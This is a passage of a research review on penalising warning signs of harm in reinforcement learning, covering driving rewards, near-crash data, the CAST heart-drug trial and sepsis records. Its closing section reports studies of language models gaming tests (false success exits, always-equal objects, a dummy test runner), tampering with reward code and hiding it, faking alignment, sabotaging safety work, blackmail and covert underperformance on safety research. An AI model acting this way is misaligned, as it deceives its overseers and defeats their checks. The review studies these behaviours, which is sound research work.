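at every step. This is −0.75 at 2 seconds and approaches −1 just before impact. The reward multiplies it by a weight of 1.5, so the charge can reach 1.5 per step, and a step lasts only 0.04 seconds. A crash costs 50 and ends the episode.

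Since the time-to-collision penalty accumulates at 25 steps a second, a long near miss might incur a larger total penalty than a crash. Suppose the car is 6 metres from a stationary vehicle and approaching at 3 metres a second, so the time to collision is 2 seconds. If it doesn't brake, it hits the vehicle after 50 steps. With the controller's discount factor of 0.99, the time-to-collision penalties add up to 53.5 and the crash adds 50 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 30.3, for a total of 83.8.

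If the agent brakes so that its speed and the gap shrink in proportion, the time to collision stays at 2 seconds and the penalty stays at 1.125 per step. The discounted total passes 83.8 after 136 steps, or 5.4 seconds, and would eventually approach 112.5. On these two terms alone, creeping up to the vehicle therefore brings a larger penalty than driving into it.

The car has a better option than either, because the rest of the reward gives it up to 1.5 per step for keeping a suitable gap, which is 2 metres at a standstill. A car that stops at that distance incurs no time-to-collision penalty and earns 1.5 per step, worth 150 over a long wait. A crash forfeits this, so the reward as a whole favours a clean stop. The paper's formula for the total reward also multiplies the crash penalty of 50 by a weight of 50. If the formula is taken literally, the penalty for a crash would be 2,500, far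 more than for any near miss.

The gap reward also discourages tailgating, which the time-to-collision penalty misses. A car following 5 metres behind another at the same 15 metres a second isn't closing in, so it receives no penalty, although it would have no time to react if the other car braked. Its gap reward, however, falls from 1.5 to about 0.4 per step, so tailgating is still rewarded, but less than keeping a proper distance.

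Kumar and colleagues report that the controller kept shorter gaps than human drivers without compromising safety, and that it handled emergencies such as sudden braking ahead. But a separate rule applies full braking whenever the gap falls below a calculated safe distance, regardless of the learned policy's output, so we can't tell from the results how much the time-to-collision penalty contributed.

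### Penalties based on safe distances

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a risk penalty more clearly. It starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for the distance a car needs in the worst case, where the car ahead brakes as hard as it can while the agent's car speeds up for a short reaction time and then brakes gently. With the paper's settings, a car at 6 metres a second needs about 9.7 metres to a stationary obstacle and 7.4 metres to a car ahead at the same speed.

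The penalty decreases smoothly as the gap grows. Considering only distance along the road, it is 1 at contact, about 0.78 at half the safe distance and 0.06 at the full safe distance. Another part of the penalty uses fixed clearances. For crossing vehicles, the calculation uses time to collision instead.

They trained agents to cross junctions without traffic lights in a driving simulator, then tested them on unseen junctions. The comparison agents had the same rewards for progress, driving style and comfort, and the same penalties for crashing or leaving the road, but no risk penalty.

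| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with the risk penalty | Left the road | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 35.7% → 26.9% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 54.0% → 39.4% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 62.7% → 51.6% |

Penalising the precursor reduced collisions by an average of 21 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Average speed rose slightly in light traffic and fell by less than 5 per cent in heavy traffic, so the cars weren't avoiding collisions simply by driving more slowly.

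However, the share of trips that ended off the road rose by almost 10 percentage points, which cancels nearly half of the gain. Abouelazm and colleagues consider this a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. Swerving off the road may sometimes be better than hitting a car, but the increase also looks like the route example, in which a penalty on the shortcut moved some of the harm to the back road. The risk penalty covers other vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road. Even with the penalty, more than a third of trips in heavy traffic ended in a collision.

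### Penalties that grow near a limit

A cap on danger usually has no effect until the agent exceeds it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes training unstable, because the policy swings back and forth across the limit. Their method, IP3O, starts to push before the limit. If x is the policy's estimated cost minus the limit, it adds a multiple of the following amount to the quantity that training minimises:

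$$\text{CELU}(x) = \begin{cases} x & x \ge 0 \\ \alpha\left(e^{x/\alpha} - 1\right) & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

Above the limit, this is an ordinary penalty. Below it, the amount is negative, so it acts as a small bonus for staying safe, which soon levels off. With α at 0.5, the push towards lower cost is 37 per cent of full strength when the policy is 0.5 below the limit and 2 per cent when it is 2 below. The agent has a reason to keep a margin but, because the bonus barely grows after that, little reason to stay far from danger.

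Hazra and colleagues compared IP3O with eight other methods for enforcing a limit on three sets of simulated robot tasks. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on two sets and was close to the best on the third. Some of the other methods earned more reward but exceeded the limit. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised IP3O's reward but led to frequent violations. In one set, a violation means moving too fast, which is a precursor of harm. The experiments on that set show that agents can keep to a speed limit, but they don't show that those agents have fewer accidents.

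### An audit of driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examines the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. It introduces eight checks for common flaws in a reward function.

One check is whether a reward function rewards behaviour, such as staying near the centre of the lane or far from other vehicles, instead of outcomes. Knox and colleagues found such shaping in 13 of the 19 papers and arguably in 2 more. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They studied 8 of the 13 papers in detail, and none of the 8 separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it might change the best policy, which can happen when shaping is not potential-based.

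Another check compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it stays parked. People would choose the parked car without hesitation. The comparison could be calculated for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score.

For the risk a reward accepts, Knox and colleagues calculate the chance of success p at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

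$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

G is the total undiscounted reward for a trip. They convert p into kilometres per collision and compare it with accident rates for American drivers. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as they estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does and its driving would still count as acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

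The remaining checks are for loopholes that trained agents exploit, missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions. Eight teams explained how they designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work for one learning algorithm and one set of roads but fail with others. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward and training set-up.

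Knox and colleagues argue that designers can start with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This answers a possible defence of the low penalties, that a realistic one would teach an inexperienced agent not to drive at all. Near-miss penalties could also be temporary. If the final crash penalty is large enough, near-miss penalties are needed only to speed up learning, and the designer can then remove them.

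### Whether later rewards pass

*Balancing Progress and Safety* cites the audit as its main motivation, but most rewards published since still fail the same calculation. The table includes only the rewards for finishing and crashing, and assigns staying parked a value of 0.

| Reward | Success | Collision | Share of trips that can end in a crash before parking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) | 25 | −10 for a vehicle, −15 for a pedestrian or cyclist | 71% or 63% |
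| Abouelazm and colleagues | 50 | −25 to −50, depending on speed | 67% to 50% |
| *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (2025) | 1 (per subgoal) | −1 | 50% |
| *SceneFactory* (2026) | 45 | −6 | 88% |

Rewards for progress along the way would make these figures more lenient still, while penalties for risky driving would make them stricter.

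Several of these rewards also penalise the car for standing still. The goal-conditioned reward subtracts 0.05 per step, so waiting for 20 steps is penalised as much as a crash. *SceneFactory* has an idle penalty with the same weight, and if it applies at every step, 120 steps of waiting are penalised as much as a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for running out of time, so that cars could wait at junctions. But their reward penalises any departure from a desired speed, which subtracts 0.125 per step when the car is stationary. After 200 steps, the total equals the penalty for the gentlest collision.

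*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) does better on the parking check. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and gives −5 for any stretch with a collision or a serious departure from the road, while a car that stands still earns about 0. The −5 is still small compared with the reward for a good stretch, which is up to 27.5 if a step of full progress is worth 1. However, a failure also forfeits any reward that would have followed.

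Other reward functions are deliberately lenient about collisions. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and pick each agent's collision penalty at random. The penalty for a crash at 10 metres a second is between 0 and 2, so the reward for eight waypoints always at least offsets it. The aim is to fill the simulator with drivers of different temperaments, including reckless ones.

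These calculations cover only the reward, and a designer may add a cap or a braking rule that is stricter than the reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no systematic method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, and considers some of those impractical to do by hand, such as testing whether a reward accidentally encourages unwanted behaviour. But the parking and break-even checks take only a few lines of arithmetic once a paper reports its reward in full.

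## Road and hospital records: whether warning signs track harm

Penalising short times to collision rests on the assumption that near misses predict crashes. Researchers have checked this against records of ordinary driving, and doctors have tested a similar assumption on heart patients. The evidence bears on whether a warning sign predicts harm and, separately, whether suppressing the sign prevents that harm.

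Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a workplace where a machine sometimes injures workers' hands and objects falling from the roof occasionally kill someone. If badly run workplaces have more of both, hand injuries will predict deaths, but putting a guard on the machine won't stop objects falling from the roof.

### A year of driving in 100 cars

Guo and colleagues used the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded about a year of everyday driving in 100 cars around Washington, DC, with cameras, radar and motion sensors. Software picked out more than 110,000 events, such as hard braking or swerving, and staff checked them on video. They found 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data. Any contact that measurably transferred energy counted as a crash, so most were minor. Only 12 of the 69 led to a police report, and 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes.

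Among 234 drivers, those with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In a statistical model, each additional near-crash was associated with 23 per cent more expected crashes, so a driver with five near-crashes would be expected to have nearly three times as many crashes as a driver with none.

Guo and colleagues also found almost perfect correlations between the two counts across types of weather and road surface. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Most driving takes place on dry roads in clear weather, so both counts would be highest there even if near-crashes said little about risk. The number of near-crashes per crash varied a lot:

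| Situation | Near-crashes | Crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with a vehicle ahead | 380 | 15 | 25 |
| Single vehicle, such as running off the road | 48 | 24 | 2 |
| Dry road | 654 | 51 | 13 |
| Wet road | 98 | 13 | 8 |
| Snowy road | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If a designer penalised every near-crash equally, and an agent had the same mix of near-crashes as these drivers, half of the total penalty would fall on conflicts with a vehicle ahead, which made up 22 per cent of crashes. Single-vehicle events, which made up 35 per cent of crashes, would receive 6 per cent of the penalty. The designer could set a separate penalty for each type based on its ratio of crashes to near-crashes, but these ratios come from human drivers and might not hold for a trained agent.

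The uneven ratios also distort estimates of what makes driving dangerous. Guo and colleagues compared the crashes with about 17,000 randomly chosen moments of normal driving. The odds that the driver was drowsy were 7.12 times as high in crashes as in normal driving, but 4.32 times as high when they pooled crashes with near-crashes. For wet, icy or snowy roads, pooling lowered the figure from 3.11 to 1.56. It lowered the estimate for all five factors they tested.

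The pooled estimates are more precise because they use many more events, but they are still biased. For road surface, the pooled 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.28 to 1.90, well below the crash-only estimate of 3.11. Guo and colleagues treat the pooled figures as lower bounds, which are useful for finding dangerous factors in small studies. A designer who based penalties on them would probably penalise risks on slippery roads too little.

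### Drivers who never brake

In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the driver reacted in all 377 near-crashes with a known response but failed to react in 9 of 14 crashes. Guo and colleagues are interested in what creates an emergency, such as distraction, so they don't regard this difference in reaction as a difference in cause. The same distraction can end in a near-crash or a crash, depending on whether the driver looks up in time.

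The difference matters more when near-crashes are penalised. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead will hit it without any evasive manoeuvre, so there is no near-crash to penalise beforehand. Training against near-crashes might teach the car to brake earlier for vehicles it detects, but not fix its failure to detect others.

Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, analysed the same data using extreme value statistics, which estimates the chance of very rare events from the most extreme measurements available. Both methods they developed showed a severe discrepancy between crashes in which the driver's car struck the one in front and near-crashes in which it almost did. The two should be consistent if crashes are the extreme end of the same scale as near-crashes. Jonasson and Rootzen also conclude that these particular crashes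 have little relevance for improving traffic safety.

The discrepancy may have two causes. Guo and colleagues found that many of the drivers who crashed never reacted, and that 11 of the 15 crashes with a vehicle ahead were too minor for a police report. The discrepancy may therefore be due as much to how minor the crashes were as to any fault in near-crashes as a warning sign. The study included too few serious crashes to show whether near-crashes predict them.

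*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), a Virginia Tech report, re-examines the question using SHRP 2, a later and larger driving study. The researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes by hand, then compared them with normal driving and with crashes at four levels of severity. They conclude that near-crashes are a practical substitute for studying events of moderate and high severity, but that more work is needed to validate them for extreme crashes, which designers most want to prevent.

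### Hard braking and dangerous roads

Hard braking is easier to record than near-crashes because nobody has to watch a video. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Across about 166,000 road segments, 18 times as many had recorded hard braking as had reported crashes.

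Segments with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after adjustment for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. The link was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking has a crash rate about 17 per cent higher in Virginia but only 1.4 per cent higher in California. Even the California coefficient is statistically significant, because there are so many segments.

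The braking data came from September 2025 and most of the crashes from earlier years. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the link can therefore only reflect things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. Their example is a stretch of Californian motorway where an entry ramp and an exit ramp are 100 metres apart, so fast-moving traffic has to cross in that distance. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its hard-braking rate was over 70 times the average for the state's motorways.

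A navigation app could use this information to send drivers another way, as long as hard braking predicts crashes. Penalising a car for braking hard is different because it would leave the ramps 100 metres apart.

### A trial that suppressed the warning sign

None of these road studies reduced the precursor and then counted crashes. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) ran the equivalent test on heart patients in the late 1980s. Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, which are a risk factor for sudden death. Drugs could suppress these beats, and CAST tested whether doing so would save lives.

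According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the patients had at least six premature heartbeats an hour but mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine, using a portable heart monitor to see whether the premature beats stopped. Of the 2,309 patients who had joined by March 1989, 1,727 responded. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison therefore had the warning sign, and a drug had already suppressed it.

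| Outcome after 10 months on average | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), a summary by the American College of Cardiology, reports one-year survival of 90 per cent on the drugs and 95 per cent on placebo.

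Moricizine went into a second trial, which the investigators also stopped early because of excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment, according to the College's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). In the long-term phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo had arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Without a placebo group, data from the same patients could have suggested that suppressing premature beats saves lives. Across the two trials, patients whose beats were easy to suppress had a 41 per cent lower rate of arrhythmic death than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, and a 34 per cent lower rate after adjusting for measured differences in their health. The reason may simply be that hearts that respond easily to a drug are in better condition. A designer could be misled in the same way by comparing agents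 that stopped showing a warning sign during training with agents that didn't, if the first group had easier tasks.

### Why the drugs killed patients

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood (ischaemia), the signal already travels unevenly. Slowing it further can let it circle back and set off the same tissue again. This is called re-entry, and it can start a fatal arrhythmia.

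Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, looked for this effect in the trial's own data. Within a year, 21 per cent of each group had an event of the kind they attributed to ischaemia, but 55 patients died in the drug group and 17 in the placebo group. Since the events were equally common in both groups, the drugs seem to have made them more likely to kill. *Increased risk of death and cardiac arrest from encainide and flecainide* (1991) reports that the drugs raised the rate of death and cardiac arrest much more after one type of heart attack, non-Q-wave infarction. Karakasis and colleagues take this as a sign that remaining ischaemia was the cause.

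The explanation fits the data but is still an inference. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, note that high drug levels may also have contributed. Deaths from heart problems other than arrhythmia were also more common on the drugs, with 17 compared with 5 on placebo. Lane and Tinker also describe a later trial of d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells. The drug was meant to reduce deaths in similar patients, but 5.0 per cent of patients died on it, compared with 3.1 per cent on placebo.

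CAST tested particular drugs in patients, most of whom had recently had a heart attack, and more than a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to restore blood flow. It therefore does not show that premature beats are harmless, or that every way of suppressing them is dangerous. Karakasis and colleagues argue that flecainide may be acceptable for some patients with stable heart disease, though the evidence is mostly observational.

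CAST shows that a treatment can suppress a sign that predicts harm and yet itself cause more of that harm. A designer who penalises a precursor in reinforcement learning doesn't choose how to suppress it. The learning algorithm finds a way, which may differ from task to task.

### Medical dead ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a medical dead end as a patient state from which death is unavoidable whatever treatments follow. They searched past patients' records for dead ends and for treatments that lead to them.

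Their method trains two networks on the same records with different rewards and no discounting. The first, the D-network, receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. The second, the R-network, receives 1 when a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. If the networks were perfectly accurate, their Q values for giving treatment a in state s would mean the following:

- −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after the treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on.
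- Q_R(s, a) is the highest achievable probability of recovery.

In a dead end, Q_D is −1 and Q_R is 0 for every treatment. Either value would be enough to identify a dead end if the networks were perfect, but they make errors, so Q_R serves as a check on Q_D.

The researchers also prove a rule for limiting dangerous treatments. If π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a treatment, the rule is

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

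When a treatment leaves at least an 80 per cent chance of death, a policy may choose it at most 20 per cent of the time. This rule limits how often the policy chooses an action and subtracts nothing from the reward. In a dead end, the limit is zero for every treatment, so no policy can satisfy the rule, and it is useful only before the patient reaches that point.

### Sepsis records

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They held out 2,942 of the patients, 282 of whom died, to test the networks.

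The researchers red-flagged a patient's state if, for the median treatment, Q_D was below −0.25 and Q_R was below 0.75. Taken literally, a Q_D of −0.25 means a 25 per cent risk of death, which is serious but far from a dead end. The researchers chose these thresholds because they separated survivors from non-survivors well, and warn doctors not to read a red flag as a certain dead end.

Two days before death, the method flagged 2.7 per cent of the patients who died as having entered a dead end, and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of survivors. If these rates applied to the whole test group, which had far more survivors, the method would flag about eight patients who died and five who lived. Flags that lasted more than eight hours were more informative, occurring in 32.6 per cent of patients who died and 0.5 per cent of survivors, or about 92 and 13 people.

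The method also rated as harmful more than 12 per cent of the treatments that non-survivors received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6 per cent. Among patients with a long enough record around their first flag, the estimated chances of survival began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that these treatments may have contributed to the decline, and that the networks rated other available treatments as safer.

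### Why the records cannot show that avoidance saves lives

Doctors give stronger treatment to patients who are getting worse, so a helpful treatment can look harmful. Suppose a high dose cuts the risk of death from 50 to 40 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 8 per cent in mild ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 severe cases and 20 of 100 mild ones. About 34 of the 100 patients on the high dose die, compared with 18 of the 100 patients not on it, even though the high dose lowered the risk of death in both groups.

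A network can account for the severity of a patient's illness only if the records describe it well enough. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that recorded decisions often depend on other information, such as a patient's lifestyle or insurance status. The networks must also estimate what would have happened under treatments that doctors rarely or never gave to similar patients.

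Another difficulty is that Fatemi and colleagues defined death as the last recorded point before an expected death, which could be when doctors disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from people they consider beyond saving and those people die, the network is trained to treat their condition as a dead end, even though the records can't show whether any of them would have lived with further treatment.

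Killian and colleagues' newer method estimates the range of possible outcomes for each treatment and judges the treatment by the average of the worst ones. It gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and increased detection by 20 per cent. Earlier warnings would give doctors more time, but they would save lives only if doctors had a better treatment to switch to. Researchers would have to give the warnings to randomly chosen doctors or wards and compare death rates with the others to measure whether they save lives. Fatemi and colleagues had not yet tested their method at a second hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice, and they warn against ever using it on its own to deny anyone treatment.

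### From these designs to a training penalty

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open about a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing drivers or road segments | Where precursors and crashes occur together | Whether crashes fall when an agent learns to avoid the precursor |
| Comparing near-crashes with crashes | Whether the two differ in severity, cause or the driver's reaction | Whether a trained agent's near-crashes resemble human ones |
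| Learning values from hospital records | Which states and treatments tend to come before death | Whether avoiding them prevents death |
| Randomly assigning a treatment that suppresses the sign | Whether that treatment reduces harm in those patients | Whether an agent's own way of suppressing a sign does so |

The last design corresponds to comparing training runs with and without the penalty, which takes more than one pair of runs, however many test episodes follow. Each of the 1,455 patients in CAST was a separate test of the drugs, but a million episodes with one trained agent are more like a million measurements of one patient. They can give a precise estimate of how often that agent causes harm, but another run with the same penalty might produce an agent that suppresses the precursor in a more dangerous way. The excess deaths on moricizine came in the first two weeks, so a designer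 who trains an agent in the real world should count harms from the start of training.

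## Whether cheating in training leads language models to worse conduct

A language model that learns programming by reinforcement learning usually earns its reward by passing tests. Some models learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers. This kind of reward hacking does limited damage, but it may be a precursor of worse misconduct, such as sabotaging safety work or deceiving the model's developers. Training models not to cheat should prevent some of that misconduct if the cheating leads to it, but not if both just have the same cause.

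### From flattery to reward tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty. The sequence began with agreeing with a user's political views and praising bad poetry. In two later tasks, the model could earn a reward by pretending that an unfinished safety checklist was complete.

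The last task was used only for testing. A user asks how many training episodes the model has completed. No file contains the answer, but the model can find a copy of the code that calculates its reward and a second file that checks whether that code has been altered. The model trained on the whole sequence rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and in 7 of these it also edited the check to hide the change. A model without this training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

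Denison and colleagues then trained the model to stop gaming the mild early tasks. This made it tamper with its reward less often but didn't stop it entirely. The model had already learned to tamper before this retraining, so the result doesn't show what penalising the milder behaviour from the start would have done.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) repeated the sequence with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but replaced the political questions with philosophical ones. They sampled answers, kept the highly rewarded ones and trained the model on those. None of the three runs led to reward tampering, and two stopped early because the model produced too few dishonest answers to train on. When they let the model see its reward and try again up to four times while generating the training examples, two of three runs produced models that tampered with their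 reward, though very rarely.

The researchers also tested models that had not been trained on any of these tasks. With repeated attempts and feedback, gpt-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2 per cent of trials, compared with none in 10,000 single attempts. Among the stronger models, the rate reached 97 per cent. A model can therefore falsify a checklist without first being trained to flatter people, so removing flattery from training would not prevent this. The researchers found no reward tampering in models that had not been trained on the milder tasks.

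### Cheating on real coding tasks

Denison and colleagues used a sequence of artificial tasks, each rewarding behaviour similar to what the next task rewarded. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used coding tasks from Anthropic's actual training and looked for misconduct that had little to do with code.

The model learned about possible hacks either from earlier training on invented documents that described them or from descriptions in the prompt. One hack ends the program with a report of success before any test can fail. Another returns an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The model was then trained on tasks where these hacks worked.

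Once the model had learned to hack, its misconduct rose on all of the researchers' tests, although the training had not rewarded it. When they asked the model about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims while hiding its own. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs. The spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated situations is called *emergent misalignment*.

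These rates come from models that researchers had deliberately taught about hacks and trained on tasks vulnerable to them, so they do not estimate how often released models behave this way.

### Preventing the cheating or permitting it

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that preventing the hacks also prevented the wider misconduct. After standard safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. More varied safety training worked better. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment hidden until something in the context triggers it.

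In *inoculation prompting*, developers state in the training prompt that hacking is acceptable for the task. When MacDiarmid and colleagues used this remedy, the models still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but their wider misconduct was 75 to 90 per cent lower.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this pattern on an open-weight model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so it could pass only by cheating, and the prompt described two hacks. For comparison, they trained the same model on a version with the loopholes closed. They then tested whether the models would blackmail somebody to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking the law, and used an automated auditor to test the models in 101 further scenarios.

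| Training | Hacking | Wider misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes open | Nearly 100% | Increased |
| Loopholes closed | Prevented | Remained low |
| Loopholes open, prompt permits hacking | Learned | Close to that of models that never hacked |
| Documents approving of hacking, then loopholes open | Nearly 100%, learned sooner | Higher than with open loopholes alone |

Closing the loopholes removes the precursor, while permitting the hacks leaves it in place but makes it less likely to lead to harm. A developer who only counted hacks would rate the inoculated model as badly as a model that hacked without permission, even though the inoculated model's wider conduct was much better.

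Permission has drawbacks. The model still learns to cheat, so its code may pass the tests without doing what users need. Jose and Stastny also note that such a prompt can make the model learn hacks faster. The permission also has to be in the training prompt. In the last row of the table, they tried to instil it beforehand, with about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find vulnerabilities. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged, but this was a poor guide to how learning to hack would affect its conduct. Its misconduct scores afterwards were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

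None of these comparisons directly tests a penalty. Closing a loophole makes a hack impossible, whereas a penalty applies only when the hack is detected. If nine hacks in ten are detected, the tenth still earns a reward, and the model may have learned from the penalties that hacking is forbidden. The inoculation results suggest that this could be harmful, because the model would be practising something it had reason to regard as wrong.

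### Why cheating might spread

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model which exploits one evaluator can learn a general habit of pursuing whatever evaluators reward. This fits the finding in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024) that models trained to exploit some flawed tasks sometimes exploit new ones. But a general habit doesn't explain very well why inoculation, which gives a model permission to hack during training, works. A model with permission gets just as much practice at exploiting the evaluator as one without it, yet is less likely to go on to blackmail people.

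A better explanation for that result is that models associate cheating with being a bad character in general, perhaps because the two go together in their training text. Training a model to cheat then also makes it more like that character, unless the prompt presents the cheating as innocent. Jose and Stastny tested whether such associations can steer what a model learns. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. After training on these documents and then learning to hack, the model gave many more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone.

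Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, offer a reason why training on narrow misconduct produces general misconduct. General misconduct fitted the training examples better than misconduct confined to the examples' subject, and was more robust to small changes in the model. The researchers could still train a model to misbehave only on that subject by adding a term that penalised unwanted changes in its outputs. The term resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for departing from known behaviour, and its success suggests that trainers may be able to limit the spread of misconduct directly.

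### Replications and failures

Other attempts in 2026 gave weaker results. In one set of experiments on the open-weight models Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, most runs produced consistent hacking, but wider misconduct varied greatly between models and tests. In the runs that used documents, most of the increase in misconduct came from the test in which the model can frame a colleague. Jose and Stastny note that this replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

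Another experiment found almost no wider misconduct. It trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on a much more varied set of vulnerable programming tasks, without describing the hacks to them in documents or prompts. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes cheated on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But scores on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests for misconduct stayed near zero, except on one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training.

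The researchers then told the models in the strongest terms that hacking was unacceptable, while still rewarding it. If practising a forbidden act were enough to cause wider misconduct, this should have done so. The models briefly hacked less, then resumed, and their wider conduct barely changed. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when trained directly on examples of bad behaviour.

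These experiments differ from MacDiarmid and colleagues' in several ways, so nobody can yet say which difference matters. Documents about hacking might teach a model to see separate tricks as one kind of wrongdoing, but misconduct also appeared in experiments that used only prompts. A varied set of hacks might teach a collection of programming tricks instead of a single habit. The effect may also depend on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models learned some exploits and were then tested on others. GPT-OSS models used the new exploits more often whether or not they were asked to hack, but Qwen models did so only when asked.

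There is nevertheless strong evidence that cheating can cause wider misconduct in the set-ups where the effect appears. Jose and Stastny compared the same model on the same problems with the loopholes open and closed, over several training runs. This rules out the explanation that the models that cheated were simply worse from the start. But nearly identical amounts of hacking led to high, low or negligible misconduct, depending on the model and how it had come across the hacks.

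### Misconduct with little warning

A penalty on cheating also can't prevent misconduct that doesn't develop from cheating. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI described how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on safety research without telling its users. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) that researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

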